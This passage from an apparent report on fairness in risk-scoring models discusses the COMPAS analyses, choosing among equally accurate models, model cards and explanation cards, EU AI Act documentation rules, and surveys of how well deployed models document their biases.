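Here p is the share of the group who re-offend, v is the third row and m is the second. In ProPublica's data, p was about 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If v had been 61% for both groups, the overall figure in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016), and m had been 38% for both, COMPAS would still have given bad ratings to 41% of the Black defendants who did not re-offend and 25% of the white defendants who did not. Much of the gap therefore follows from the difference in recorded re-offending, and whether a court may act on that difference is a question about justice.

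*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that an error in the journalists' dataset had inflated the two-year rate of re-offending from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error distorts figures like those in the third row but hardly changes those in the first two, so it does not undermine ProPublica's main evidence.

ProPublica also tried to trace the cause. After a statistical adjustment for criminal history, later offences, age and sex, Black defendants were still 45% more likely than white ones to get a higher-risk rating, and 77% more likely on the separate score for violent crime. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, argue that this analysis was faulty because it assumed that the score depends on age in a straight line. They looked for the lowest score at each age, which should belong to people with no other risk factors, and inferred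 this curve:

| Age | Contribution of age to the raw COMPAS score |
|---|---|
| Up to 33 | −0.056 × age − 0.179 |
| 33 to 50 | −0.032 × age − 0.963 |
| Over 50 | −0.021 × age − 1.541 |

The score falls by 0.56 between ages 20 and 30, but by only 0.21 between ages 55 and 65. Black defendants in the data were younger on average, so if an analysis models the effect of age incorrectly, part of that effect can look like an effect of race. When Rudin and colleagues subtracted the age curve from the scores and tried to predict the remainder, adding race to the inputs of their best model reduced its typical error only from 0.520 to 0.506.

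They could not confirm their own account either, because they had none of the answers to the questions about work, education and drug use. Criminal history explained surprisingly little of the score, which raises the possibility that COMPAS relies on questions such as how hard the person finds it to get a job above the minimum wage. Such a question could easily be a proxy for race. Northpointe could have settled the matter by publishing the formula, but ProPublica reports that the company gave only the basics and called the specific calculations proprietary. Rudin suspects that the formula is simple enough to read, in which case COMPAS is a black box only because its owner keeps the formula secret.

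So outsiders could detect the disparity, but secrecy prevented them from tracing its source. Rudin, Wang and Coker do not accept the gap in error rates as evidence of bias, partly because a model that uses only age is just as "unfair" by the same measure. The gap may still be harmful, because age can be a proxy for race. The age-only model is also a reason not to expect too much from transparency, since it still has the disparity even though no model could be easier to read.

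Secrecy also harms individuals by making errors hard to contest. A parole board turned down Glenn Rodríguez after someone made a mistake on his COMPAS form. He found the mistake but could not get the decision changed, because he could not show that it had affected his score. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism* (2020) lists possible violations of due process among the main problems with secret scores. Long forms make such mistakes likely. If staff get 1% of entries wrong, about three-quarters of forms with 137 entries will contain an error, compared with 3% of forms with three entries.

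### Many models with the same accuracy

A developer who wants a readable model, or a fairer one, has more freedom than the search for "the best model" suggests. The Rashomon set contains every model of a given type whose error is close to the minimum:

R(ε) = all models f for which L(f) ≤ L(best) + ε

L is the error, or loss, and ε is how much more error than the best model's the developer will tolerate. If the best model is wrong in 20% of cases and ε is one percentage point, every model that is wrong in at most 21% of cases belongs to the set. The statistician Leo Breiman took the name from Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a killing.

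Models in the set can make very different predictions about the same individuals. When two models disagree about a yes-or-no outcome, one of them must be wrong, so the share of cases on which they disagree can't exceed the sum of their error rates, which is 41% in this example.

Rudin uses the Rashomon set, the set of models that fit the data about equally well, to explain why accurate interpretable models should be common. If the set contains many different models, some of them are probably simple. Rudin presents this as a theory that has some support but has not been proven.

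The same freedom lets a developer search for a less discriminatory model by setting an acceptable error and then finding the model with the smallest disparity among those that meet it. This search matters in American employment and housing law, where a company can defend a disparity as a business necessity but may still lose if someone shows that a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same purpose. Federal credit regulators no longer accept such claims, but a lender can still run the search.

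Langlade and colleagues measured how much the choice of model matters for points scores. On the Taiwanese credit data, they calculated the largest and smallest possible differences between women and men in predicted defaults, for a given error margin and number of terms. A margin of 1% means the model's error lies at most 1% of the way from the best score's error to the error of a model that makes the same prediction for everyone.

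| Terms allowed | Error margin | Worst for women (points) | Best for women (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1% | 16.0 more predicted defaults | 5.9 fewer |
| 15 | 10% | 21.5 more | 12.0 fewer |
| 9 | 1% | No score is accurate enough | No score is accurate enough |
| 9 | 10% | 12.4 more | 0.9 more |

In the first row, a bank could choose among scores of practically equal accuracy, ranging from one that predicts default far more often for women to one that slightly favours them. A bank that chose on accuracy alone would not know where in that range its score fell. The figures are averages over five samples of 500 customers, and the researchers measured accuracy on the same customers they used to fit the scores, so the range might be narrower in practice.

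### What a deliberate search gains

Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025), in *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, asked how much better a deliberate search does than picking an accurate model at random. Their method reverses the decisions that can be changed with the least loss of accuracy. If an applicant has a 52% chance of repaying, predicting repayment is right 52% of the time and predicting default is right 48%, so switching the prediction from repayment to default adds 0.04 expected errors. For an applicant with a 90% chance, it would add 0.8.

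Changing decisions on borderline cases can close a gap in approval rates between groups with little loss of accuracy. Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants, half of them women, and refuses 50 women who each have about a 47.5% chance of repaying. Approving them would raise the women's approval rate by 10 percentage points and lower expected accuracy by 0.25 percentage points.

Dai and colleagues tried this on three standard datasets. In German credit records and American health records, they removed the whole gap between groups in favourable predictions while losing less than half a percentage point of accuracy. In census data on income, removing the gap meant losing slightly more than two points. Picking models at random did much worse. On the German data, with a two-point margin, the fairest of 40 random picks would have reduced the disparity by 46%. On the health data, random picks from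 the whole set hardly helped, although picks from a smaller set of linear models did better.

The figures are upper limits because Dai and colleagues counted every possible list of decisions as a "model", including lists that no training method would produce. Their search for equal approval rates also in effect sets a different cut-off for each group, because it takes the refusals nearest the cut-off from one group and the approvals nearest the cut-off from the other. This uses the protected attribute directly, and legal scholars disagree about when a company may do so. Choosing the fairest of several finished models is legally safer but brings smaller gains.

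The changes can also affect groups unequally. In the German data, removing the disparity reversed the predictions for 11.6% of women and 3.3% of men. Many of those women presumably benefited, but the reversals also show how many of their original decisions had been nearly arbitrary.

Searching the Rashomon set works less well when places are scarce. In *Allocation Multiplicity*, Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied how to choose patients for extra care, using an artificial version of the hospital data from the health-cost study. They simulated hospitals that choose among 1,000 patients at a time, and generated hundreds of near-equal models by four methods. To test for bias, they divided the average number of chronic illnesses among the selected Black patients by the average among the selected white patients. A ratio above 1 suggests that Black patients had to be sicker to get a place.

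The fairest selection that any of the four methods found had a ratio of about 1.2, yet another possible selection had a ratio of about 0.9 and included just as many patients who qualified for the programme. Depending on the method, between 10% and 30% of qualified patients never got a place under any model. The models used different formulas but all rated these same patients as poor candidates.

Jain and colleagues built the 0.9 selection from records of who later became ill, so no hospital could have chosen it in advance. They also generated their models without trying to make them fair, and a deliberate search for fairer ones might have improved on 1.2. The group of patients whom every model rejected is more worrying. If the inputs make a qualified person look like a bad candidate, a different formula with the same inputs may not help. The hospital would need better information, or could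 give some of its places by lottery to patients near the cut-off.

A model that is fair on old data may also be unfair to new applicants. The developer should therefore measure the disparity again on cases not used in the search, and keep measuring it once the model is in use.

### When simplicity harms a group

A limit on a model's size can rule out fairer models. In the Taiwanese credit data, every nine-term score within the 10% margin predicted more defaults for women than for men, on average. Langlade and colleagues overstate this result when they call discrimination against women "certifiably inevitable" under those limits. The most favourable score for women had an average difference of 0.9 points, with a standard deviation of 10.8 across the five samples, so a score could probably have favoured women in at least some samples.

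The pattern was stronger in the COMPAS data. With only five terms and a 20% margin, every score predicted re-offending at least 18.7 points more often for Black defendants than for everyone else. A score needed at least 14 terms to come within the 1% margin, so on these data a strict limit on terms also reduced accuracy. A company could abuse such results by choosing a tiny model and then claiming that the disparity was unavoidable, when it could have allowed more terms.

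*Simplicity Creates Inequity* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2019) gives a theoretical reason to expect problems from simple rules, which group different people together and can make group membership look informative when it is not. Suppose a lender's simplified rule records only whether a career gap is longer than one year. People with gaps of one to two years repay 80% of the time, and people with longer gaps repay 60% of the time, whatever their sex. Of the applicants with gaps over a year, three-quarters of the women but only a quarter of the men have gaps longer than two years. Under the simplified rule, sex therefore appears to predict repayment, because the women in this group repay 65% of the time and the men 75%.

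Among people the rule treats as identical, women therefore repay 65% of the time and men 75%. The lender could make its simple rule more accurate by penalising women, but that would disadvantage a woman with an 18-month gap even though she is as reliable as a man with the same gap. If the lender recorded the exact length of each gap, including sex would not make the rule more accurate.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan also proved that, under their assumptions, for any simple rule there is a more complex one that is both more accurate and fairer to the disadvantaged group. This doesn't hold for every complex model, and a black box trained only for accuracy may well be worse. The better rule can also be readable. For example, a curve for the length of the career gap would fix the lender's problem and be easy to read.

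Making a model more detailed may not remove its proxies. Amsterdam piloted a readable welfare-fraud model that still treated groups unequally.

### Text, images and mixed systems

Rudin's second premise is about structured data, and it is much weaker for pictures and text. A single pixel has no meaning that a rule could use. For pictures, Rudin proposes a neural network that compares parts of a new image with parts of training images. To identify a sparrow, it might match the head, throat and feathers to stored examples, then add up the similarities. The network actually computes its answer from these matches, and such networks have come close to the accuracy of the black boxes they were built from.

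Identifying birds is an easy test, though. In a medical scan, a doctor may see that the network rates two patches of lung as similar without knowing which aspect of them matters. Rudin also accepts that explanations can catch some errors in images. One network for chest X-rays had learned to use the word "portable", printed on images from a particular kind of machine, and Rudin thinks either an interpretable model or an explained black box would have exposed this.

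Leonelli (2026) argues in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* that the choice Rudin described has often disappeared for language models: "One cannot replace an LLM with a decision tree." Leonelli proposes using the language model only for reading. In a decision about welfare benefits, it would extract facts such as employment status, income and residency from an application. A Bayesian network, a diagram of how facts affect one another's probability, would then do the reasoning, and officials and claimants could inspect the network.

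This design is only a proposal, and Leonelli describes the translation from text into fixed facts as unsolved. Bias could enter at that step, for instance if the language model were less likely to recognise informal or foreign work as employment. But an applicant can check a list of extracted facts far more easily than a language model's judgement of their whole application. Employers who use language models to screen CVs could do something similar, by having the model extract qualifications and experience and then ranking candidates with a published points score.

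Some systems combine a readable model and a black box by dividing the people between them. Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed*, give an example for predicting re-offending:

| Step | If the person is... | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 or over with no prior crimes | Predict no re-offending |
| 2 | otherwise, aged 24–30 with more than five prior crimes | Predict re-offending |
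| 3 | otherwise, 30 or over with one to three prior crimes | Predict no re-offending |
| 4 | anyone else | Ask the black box |

A 35-year-old with a clean record can see exactly why the prediction was favourable, but a 20-year-old with the same record always goes to the black box. To measure this kind of inequality, the researchers calculated the share of each group that gets a readable decision and subtracted the lowest share from the highest. They trained thousands of models with four methods on three datasets, and in several cases the difference came close to 100 percentage points, so nearly everyone in one group got a readable decision and hardly anyone in another did.

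The differences were usually largest when the two parts of the system each handled a substantial share of the cases. On the COMPAS data, one method gave readable decisions to Black defendants less often than to other groups. Age may be part of the reason, because rules like the ones above favour older people and the Black defendants in these data were younger.

Jabbar Zare and colleagues largely corrected this by changing two of the methods to reject any set of rules that produced a difference of more than five points in the training data. The change reduced the differences on new cases, had little effect on accuracy and made the rule lists only slightly longer. An organisation that uses a mixed system therefore has no good excuse for not checking which people each part handles.

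### Choosing between them

A readable model is the better starting point when the inputs are a modest number of meaningful facts, as in most decisions about loans, bail and benefits. The developer should fit the best readable model and the best black box, then compare their errors on new cases separately for each group. If the results are close, the readable model is clearly better for finding bias, because auditors can see every input, applicants can recalculate their own scores, and staff know which circumstances the model ignores. These advantages matter most when the records are likely to contain mistakes, or when past treatment has distorted the outcome, as it did for patients with asthma.

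The developer should not set the model's size limit too low. If a nine-term score disadvantages women and a 15-term score does not, the six extra terms are worth the added complexity. Searching for the least discriminatory model within whatever limit seems reasonable is also worthwhile, because the most accurate model is unlikely to be the fairest.

A black box is easier to justify when it makes noticeably fewer mistakes than an interpretable model and those mistakes matter. If a hospital screens 100,000 scans, one percentage point of accuracy means 1,000 more patients classified correctly. The case is stronger if the improvement reaches groups that the interpretable model serves badly, rather than going mostly to people it already serves well. The organisation must also be able to learn the true outcomes and test the black box by group, because it can't rely on explanations to reveal what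 those tests miss. A hospital often learns later whether a patient was ill, but a lender doesn't learn whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

Keeping a simple formula secret doesn't make it more accurate, so a company that does this needs another justification. The usual one is that people would game a published score. Rudin replies that a good score should reward real improvement. If borrowers raise their scores by paying bills on time, the lender gets what it wants. Gaming is a more serious concern for inputs that people can change without becoming less risky to lend to, such as the wording of an application, but a lender would also find it hard to defend using those inputs to an applicant.

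## What should a record of a model's biases and limits contain?

Reading a model's formula isn't enough to learn all its biases and limits. If the career-gap lender published its formula, outsiders still wouldn't know which past borrowers the lender fitted it to, how many good borrowers it turns away in each group, or whether anyone tested it on disabled applicants. With a black box, they wouldn't have the formula either. Someone has to record these facts, and researchers have proposed several formats for this.

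### Four kinds of record

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru et al., 2021) proposes that each dataset have a datasheet explaining why people collected the data, what it contains, how they gathered and labelled it, and which uses would be unwise. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell et al., 2019) proposes the model card, which covers a single trained model. IBM researchers proposed factsheets, which a supplier fills in for an AI service as a whole. A system card describes a finished product, including the filters, cut-offs and human steps around the model. AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic also use "system card" for the long reports they publish with new language models.

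| Record | Bias it can expose | Bias it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Groups with few records; missing outcomes for refused applicants; uneven labelling | Bias from the way a model uses the data |
| Model card | Different error rates between groups; disputed inputs | Bias from other parts of the product |
| Supplier's factsheet | Uses the supplier never tested; no plan for checking results after the sale | Conditions at a particular customer |
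| System card | Bias from earlier filters, cut-offs and staff overrides | Faults in the data, unless it includes the datasheets |

An accurate record of one part of a system can be misleading about the whole system. Suppose a recruiter's software discards some CVs with a crude filter and then ranks the rest with a model. The filter lets through 80% of qualified men and 60% of qualified women, and the model picks half of the remaining candidates in each group. The software therefore selects 40% of qualified men and 30% of qualified women, but a model card for the ranking model would truthfully report no difference in selection rates.

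*Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) lists 43 things that model documentation should cover, drawn mostly from 26 guidelines on AI ethics. It compares the list with three formats: model cards, IBM's factsheets and a University of Bristol format for documenting explanations. Only IBM's format covers how the developer will keep a model accurate after release. This omission from the other two is serious because a model that treats groups alike at launch may stop doing so when the applicants change. But fewer people would be willing to write a card with 43 entries, and the paper acknowledges the trade-off between detail and ease of use.

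### The fields of a model card

The card that Mitchell and colleagues designed has nine sections.

| Section | What it should contain | Bias that a blank could conceal |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Version, date, inputs, owner, any model it builds on | Bias from an update or from another model |
| Intended use | The decisions and people it is for; uses to avoid | Poor results for people it was not built for |
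| Factors | Groups and conditions that may affect results | A disparity in a group nobody considered |
| Metrics | Measures of error, cut-offs, and the reasons for choosing them | Wrongful refusals behind a good average |
| Evaluation data | Who is in the test, and how the developer knows the outcomes | A group missing from the test |
| Training data | Source, period, labels, number of records per group | Thin data; past discrimination in the labels |
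| Quantitative analyses | Results for each group and combination of groups | The size of any disparity |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms, disputed choices | A proxy that the developers knew about and kept |
| Caveats and recommendations | What remains untested; what users should do | A known problem that nobody acts on |

The record should also have a separate line for the target, the outcome that the model predicts, because none of the nine headings is for it. If hospitals had read that the health-cost algorithm "predicts total medical costs next year", somebody might have asked whether costs were a fair measure of need. Tests of how well it predicted costs would not have raised that question.

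The metrics section matters because the choice of metric can determine whether a reader notices a bias. The bank from the beginning, which approved 85% of good borrowers in group A and 70% in group B, could report only its accuracy. If a decision counts as correct when the bank approves someone who would repay or refuses someone who would not, the bank decides correctly for 410 of 500 applicants in group A (82%) and 390 of 500 in group B (78%). This 4-point difference has a margin of error of about 5 points, so a reader could reasonably attribute it to chance. In the same 1,000 decisions, the 15-point difference in approvals among good borrowers has a margin of error of 7 points and is very unlikely to be due to chance.

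The first section is harder to fill in for language models. Developers often train one model on text or feedback from another, but Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, point out that developers rarely disclose this in any standard way. An employer who screens CVs with such a model can't tell whether it has inherited behaviour from another model. Chae and colleagues propose a "safety card" for models that anyone can download. The card would record which other models shaped the model, how its developers trained its behaviour, and how it performed in safety tests.

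### A warning that somebody can act on

Chae and colleagues also criticise safety sections that give only general disclaimers, such as "may generate harmful content", and omit the test method, the failures observed and the conditions that cause them. The equivalent in lending would be "this model may contain bias". That is true of nearly every lending model, so it doesn't help a lender decide which refusals to check or whether to buy the model.

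A usable warning includes the group affected, the measure, the size of the difference, its uncertainty, the conditions under which it appears, and what the user must do. The example below does this for HarbourScore, an invented lending model with invented results.

| Field | Specimen entry: HarbourScore 2.1 (invented) |
|---|---|
| Use | Personal loans of £1,000 to £10,000 in the UK. Not for mortgages or business loans. |
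| Target | No payment more than 90 days late in the first two years. |
| Test data | 1,000 women and 1,000 men who applied in early 2023. All received loans whatever their score, so we know who repaid: 800 women and 800 men. |
| Known bias | At the standard cut-off, the model approves 76% of women who repay and 85% of men who repay. The difference is 9 points (95% interval: 5 to 13). |
| Conditions | Among good borrowers with a career gap of over a year, it approves 162 of 300 women and 33 of 60 men. Among the rest, it approves 446 of 500 women and 647 of 740 men. |
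| Required action | Do not refuse anyone with a career gap of over a year on the score alone. A trained reviewer must decide, ignoring the gap. Measure the difference again after six months, and stop all automatic refusals if it exceeds 5 points. |
| Not established | Results for disabled applicants. Only 45 good borrowers reported a disability, and 30% of applicants left the question blank. |

The row on conditions is the most useful for tracing the bias. The model approves about 54% of good borrowers with long career gaps, whether they are women or men, so most of the disparity arises because far more women have long gaps. The previous row shows the disparity but not that career gaps act as a proxy for gender.

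The figures alone don't determine the required action. Someone decided that a 9-point difference was too large and a 5-point difference was tolerable, and the record should name that person so that others can challenge the decision. The record should also state the action, because people in the loan experiments who learned about a disparity often didn't know which decisions to change.

Few real lenders could supply the test data, because they would have to lend to 2,000 people regardless of risk. Without such an experiment, the card should state how the developer estimated whether refused applicants would have repaid.

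### How many people were in the test?

Test results for a small group can be badly wrong by chance. If a model is right about a share p of the n people tested, the usual 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

| Test cases in the group | Margin at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|
| 20 | 17.5 points |
| 50 | 11.1 points |
| 200 | 5.5 points |
| 1,000 | 2.5 points |

If a model is 80% accurate on 50 cases, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 69% to 91%. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many cases. The formula for this range is only rough for very small groups, so statisticians use other methods for them.

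The sample size, n, should count only the people the measure covers. If a card reports the approval rate among applicants who would repay, and 30 of a group's 50 applicants would, the margin of error is 14 points, not the 11 points that using all 50 would give. If developers leave out the margins, readers may mistake a chance difference for bias, or take "no significant difference" as evidence of fairness when the test was too small to detect a difference.

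Small numbers become a bigger problem when groups intersect, and developers can't avoid it by testing one attribute at a time. Suppose a model approves good borrowers at these rates, and the four groups are the same size:

| | Women | Men | Women and men together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 70% | 90% | 80% |
| White | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| Black and white together | 80% | 80% | 80% |

A model card that reports results separately by sex and by race could show no gap in either breakdown, even if Black women and white men are 20 points worse off than Black men and white women.

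Testing every combination of attributes takes a lot of data. In a random test sample of 2,000 people, half may be women, a tenth may belong to an ethnic minority and a fifth may be over 60. If these attributes are unrelated, the sample will contain about 20 minority women over 60, and the margin of error for them will be 17.5 points. Reducing it to 2.5 points would take a random sample of 100,000. Recruiting extra test cases from the small groups is much cheaper.

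Making many comparisons also produces false alarms. Two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands make 40 combinations, and a developer who tests each at the 5% level should expect about two apparent disparities even if the model is fair. A card should therefore give the total number of comparisons, including those that found no disparity.

Often the developer doesn't know who belongs to which group. Suppose a model approved 240 of the 300 good borrowers who said they were disabled (80%), and another 100 good borrowers were disabled but didn't say so. The true approval rate for good borrowers with disabilities could be anywhere from 60%, if the model refused all 100, to 85%, if it approved them all. Some developers guess ethnicity from names and addresses, which tends to make disparities look smaller. If two groups are the same size and the guesses are wrong for a random fifth of each,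 a true difference of 10 points will show up as 6. The card should state where the group labels came from, how many are missing and how often they are wrong.

In Europe, organisations have sometimes lacked a legal basis for collecting these labels. The European Union's 2026 amendment to the AI Act now allows both providers and deployers to use sensitive data, a category that includes ethnicity and health but not age or sex, to detect and correct bias. The use must be strictly necessary, and other data, including synthetic data, must be inadequate for the task. Organisations must also keep other parties from seeing the sensitive data. On a plain reading, a lender couldn't use this permission to send its applicants' ethnicity to the company that built the model. Organisations must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, so the written record may be the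 only lasting evidence of what a test found.

### Recording the limits of an explanation

Explanations have limits, which the people who receive them usually can't see. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2026) describes a hypothetical 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in the bank. Her lender refuses her a loan and advises her to raise her balance to $14,000. She plans to earn $5,000 more a year, save the extra income and apply again at 34.

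Her plan could easily fail. She assumes that a balance above $14,000 would be as good as exactly $14,000, and that being older and better paid won't count against her. She may also assume that the lender gives similar people the same advice. Any of these assumptions could be false for a complex model, although the advice would still be a correct counterfactual if she changed only her balance.

An explanation card adds the missing conditions. The provider, who can examine the model, looks for a range of cases around the suggested change in which the model always approves the loan. Advice to become case x′ is stable if there are lower limits l and upper limits u on the inputs, with x′ between them, such that

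for every case x between l and u: f(x) ≥ t

where f is the model's score and t is the cut-off. The researchers' example card comes from a decision tree that they trained on German credit records, with amounts in Deutschmarks (DM).

| Part of the card | Content |
|---|---|
| Decision and advice | Refused for lack of savings; open a savings account and save 100 DM |
| The advice stays valid if | Savings are above 100 DM and the applicant does not open a checking account |
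| No effect on the decision | Housing; other credits |
| Changes that may void the advice | A different job, a different number of dependants, and other changes |
| Who else gets the same refusal and advice | Similar applicants under 26.5 with no checking account and less than 100 DM saved |

Hardly anyone would guess the condition about the checking account. An applicant who opened both kinds of account in one bank visit could no longer rely on the advice.

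The last row is useful to someone looking for bias. A limit of 26.5 years must come from a question about age in the tree, so the applicant knows that the model uses her age. She doesn't learn whether a 27-year-old with the same record would get the loan, but she knows to ask. The card also doesn't show whether the advice would still apply after she turns 27, and a better card would.

These conditions also address a problem from the team's 2025 work, in which counterfactuals for complex models often gave recipients no certain knowledge about other cases. Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual does provide such knowledge if it comes with a stable range around either the suggested change or the applicant's present situation. The card also shows when that range is too narrow to be useful.

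Their card for SHAP is harder to read. It is meant to help a doctor understand a prediction of heart disease, and it charts the SHAP values of the 50 most similar patients. Dotted lines show how far the prediction could move if a patient's age changed. In one example, the SHAP values rise with age, although the patient's predicted risk would fall as age increased. The dotted lines are far apart in this case, which is a sign that the doctor should not read the chart as the effect of age. The researchers hope someone will design a simpler version, and they leave user testing to future work.

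An explanation card doesn't replace a model card, because it gives no results by group.

### What European law requires

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to write technical documentation for the authorities (Article 11) and to give deployers instructions for use (Article 13). Annex IV lists what the technical documentation must contain. The table draws on the current texts in the European Commission's *Annex IV* and *Article 13*.

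| Subject | Technical documentation, for authorities | Instructions for use, for deployers |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Intended purpose; what the system optimises for | Intended purpose |
| Data | Datasheets on origin, selection, labelling and cleaning, where relevant | Relevant information on the data, when appropriate |
| Groups | Accuracy for specific groups | Performance for specific groups, when appropriate |
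| Discrimination | Measures of potentially discriminatory impacts; foreseeable sources of discrimination | Known or foreseeable circumstances that may put fundamental rights at risk |
| Evidence | Test logs; dated and signed test reports | Expected accuracy and how the provider measured it |

A lender that rents a model could therefore get less information about groups than the regulator does. Under this wording, the provider of a credit score could argue that results by group are not "appropriate", though it would struggle to make the case. Annex IV is also qualified, because its whole list applies only "as applicable to the relevant AI system".

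The emphasis on accuracy is another weakness. The bank could report accuracy of 82% and 78% without revealing that it rejects good borrowers in group B at twice the rate. A regulator could still ask for more information, because Annex IV also covers discriminatory impacts and requires the provider to explain why its metrics are appropriate.

Applicants who know which system a lender or employer uses will be able to read its instructions for use, because providers must put these in a public EU database, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement and migration. Providers don't have to publish the technical documentation, but the 2026 amendment lets public bodies that enforce equality law request it through the authority that supervises the system. Smaller companies may document their systems on a simplified form that the Commission has to design, and the European Commission's *Article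 11* obliges the bodies that certify systems to accept it. If the Commission shortens the part on groups, people who apply to a small lender will have less protection than those who apply to a large one.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union moved them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as credit scores and CV screening, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It attributed the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities. The exemption for older systems allows a provider that has sold even one copy before the deadline to keep selling the same model to new private customers without meeting these requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly.

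Much will depend on the technical standards, because regulators will presume that a provider who follows an officially recognised standard complies with the act. The draft standard on bias is prEN 18283, *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026). DIN, the German standards body, lists an English version from November 2026. The draft covers bias from design choices and from data, including data that developers use only for testing. It includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". A provider that never specified equal treatment of women might argue that a disparity was not "unwanted", although discrimination law would still apply. *Standardised bias?*, an article on the European standards bodies, questions whether handling bias through such standards is feasible or legitimate.

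### Applicants the provider has never seen

A provider usually writes the record before it knows who will buy the model, so it can't know who the model will be used on. For example, among good borrowers in the test of the invented HarbourScore, 38% of women and 8% of men had long career gaps. At a lender that serves many parents, those shares might be 60% and 10%. If the model's approval rates for people with and without long gaps stayed the same, it would approve 68% of women and 84% of men among that lender's good borrowers. The difference would be 16 points instead of the 9 in the test, even though the model and its card had not changed.

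The lender could work this out in advance because the specimen gives separate results for people with and without long gaps. Publishing results this way is an easy remedy, but it works only if the approval rates carry over to the new applicants. They might not if, for instance, those applicants had much lower incomes than the people in the test.

Deployers are safer running their own tests and adding the results to the record. The 2026 amendment gives them a legal basis for using sensitive data in these tests, partly because deployers can cause bias themselves, but it doesn't require them to test. Small lenders also have too few cases for precise results. A lender with 50 good borrowers in a group would again have the 11-point margin of error. Several lenders could send the provider their totals for each group, without personal records, and the provider could combine them and publish an updated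 card.

Providers can also restrict how customers use a model. Chae and colleagues argue that a card only informs people, so developers should pair it with a usage policy and a licence that makes the policy enforceable. In Europe, a company that turns a general-purpose system into a high-risk one, such as a CV screener, takes over the provider's duties. Under the amended act, the original developer must then tell the company about known limitations and failures and give it access for testing. But the developer doesn't have this duty if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. An employer who ignored that restriction could therefore have to document the screener's biases without the developer's help.

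The objection about unknown applicants applies mainly to results by group. The target, the inputs, the source of the training data and the reasons for keeping a disputed input are the same wherever a lender uses the model, and often only the provider knows them. A sensible record would therefore have one part from the provider, with these facts and its test results, and one from the deployer, with its cut-off, results by group and staff overrides. Both parts need a date and a model version, because a new cut-off or an update can immediately make the old results wrong.

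## How well are biases and limits documented in deployed systems?

A model card or register entry can be useless for finding bias because it is shallow, wrong, out of date or impossible to find. Most surveys of real documentation count how many records exist and how much they cover. Checking whether a record is accurate is much harder because it requires access to the system as well as the document.

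### Shared models

Many developers share their models on Hugging Face, a website where anyone can download them. Most of these models are components rather than finished decision systems, but an employer or lender can build a system with one. The model card, a document published with the model, may be that company's only source of information about the model's faults.

Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026), in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, found model cards for 993 of the 1,000 most popular models in a set of about 944,000. Only 231 of the 926 cards in English contained at least 1,000 words of description, not counting code. Length is a crude measure of documentation quality, though, since the specimen entry for the invented HarbourScore model is only about 200 words long, and a developer could easily write 1,000 words without mentioning bias.

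Chae and colleagues searched the cards of the 500 most-downloaded models in January 2026 for words related to safety. All but two models had a card, but only 183 cards (37%) contained a term from the category for harmful bias, compared with 256 for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers. A keyword search can't distinguish "may contain bias" from a full table of error rates by group, so the share of cards that report an actual test for bias is probably well below 37%.

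The number of these terms in a card varied with the developer but not with the model's popularity. Cards from Meta and Google contained more of them than cards for Alibaba's Qwen models. So an employer can't assume that a model with millions of downloads has a thorough card.

*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) sorted the contents of 100 Hugging Face model cards into 11 categories and rated each category as detailed, mentioned or absent. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, its computing requirements and the metrics used to evaluate it. About 60% covered bias and fairness, often superficially. Chae and colleagues reported a lower figure, probably because the two teams chose different models and counted in different ways. Both teams found that developers describe how to run a model far more often than they describe whom it might harm.

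Chae and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which the sections on bias, risks and limitations were often underdeveloped, including Liang and colleagues' 2024 analysis of 32,000 Hugging Face model cards.

Software can now write missing model cards, but it can't replace tests that were never run. Toma and colleagues gave a language model the papers and files that came with 48 models and had it write a card for each. Twenty-six of the cards were entirely correct, and most of the others had only minor errors. The quality depended mainly on whether the model had an accompanying paper, and the software did worse on sections that require judgement, such as caveats and recommendations. If nobody has measured a model's error rates for women and men, the software may fill that section with a plausible guess instead of leaving it blank.

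### General-purpose models

The companies that make the leading language models publish much longer documents. Mamirov and colleagues reviewed the documents for five models from 2025: Gemini 3, Grok 4.1, Llama 4, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5. OpenAI's document for GPT-5 had the most extensive safety tests, including attempts by outside teams to make the model misbehave. Anthropic's document for Claude 4.5 had the most detail on the system as a whole, such as the risks of letting it act on its own. The main subjects the researchers list for the five documents include biological risks, cyberattacks, deception and energy use, but not decisions about jobs, loans or benefits. The documents may still cover such decisions, but evidently don't focus on them.

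The researchers also built an automatic scoring system and applied it to 50 models. For each item on a list, the system searches the web for public documentation, and three language models vote on whether the information is detailed, superficial or absent. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored around 80%, while most providers scored below 60%.

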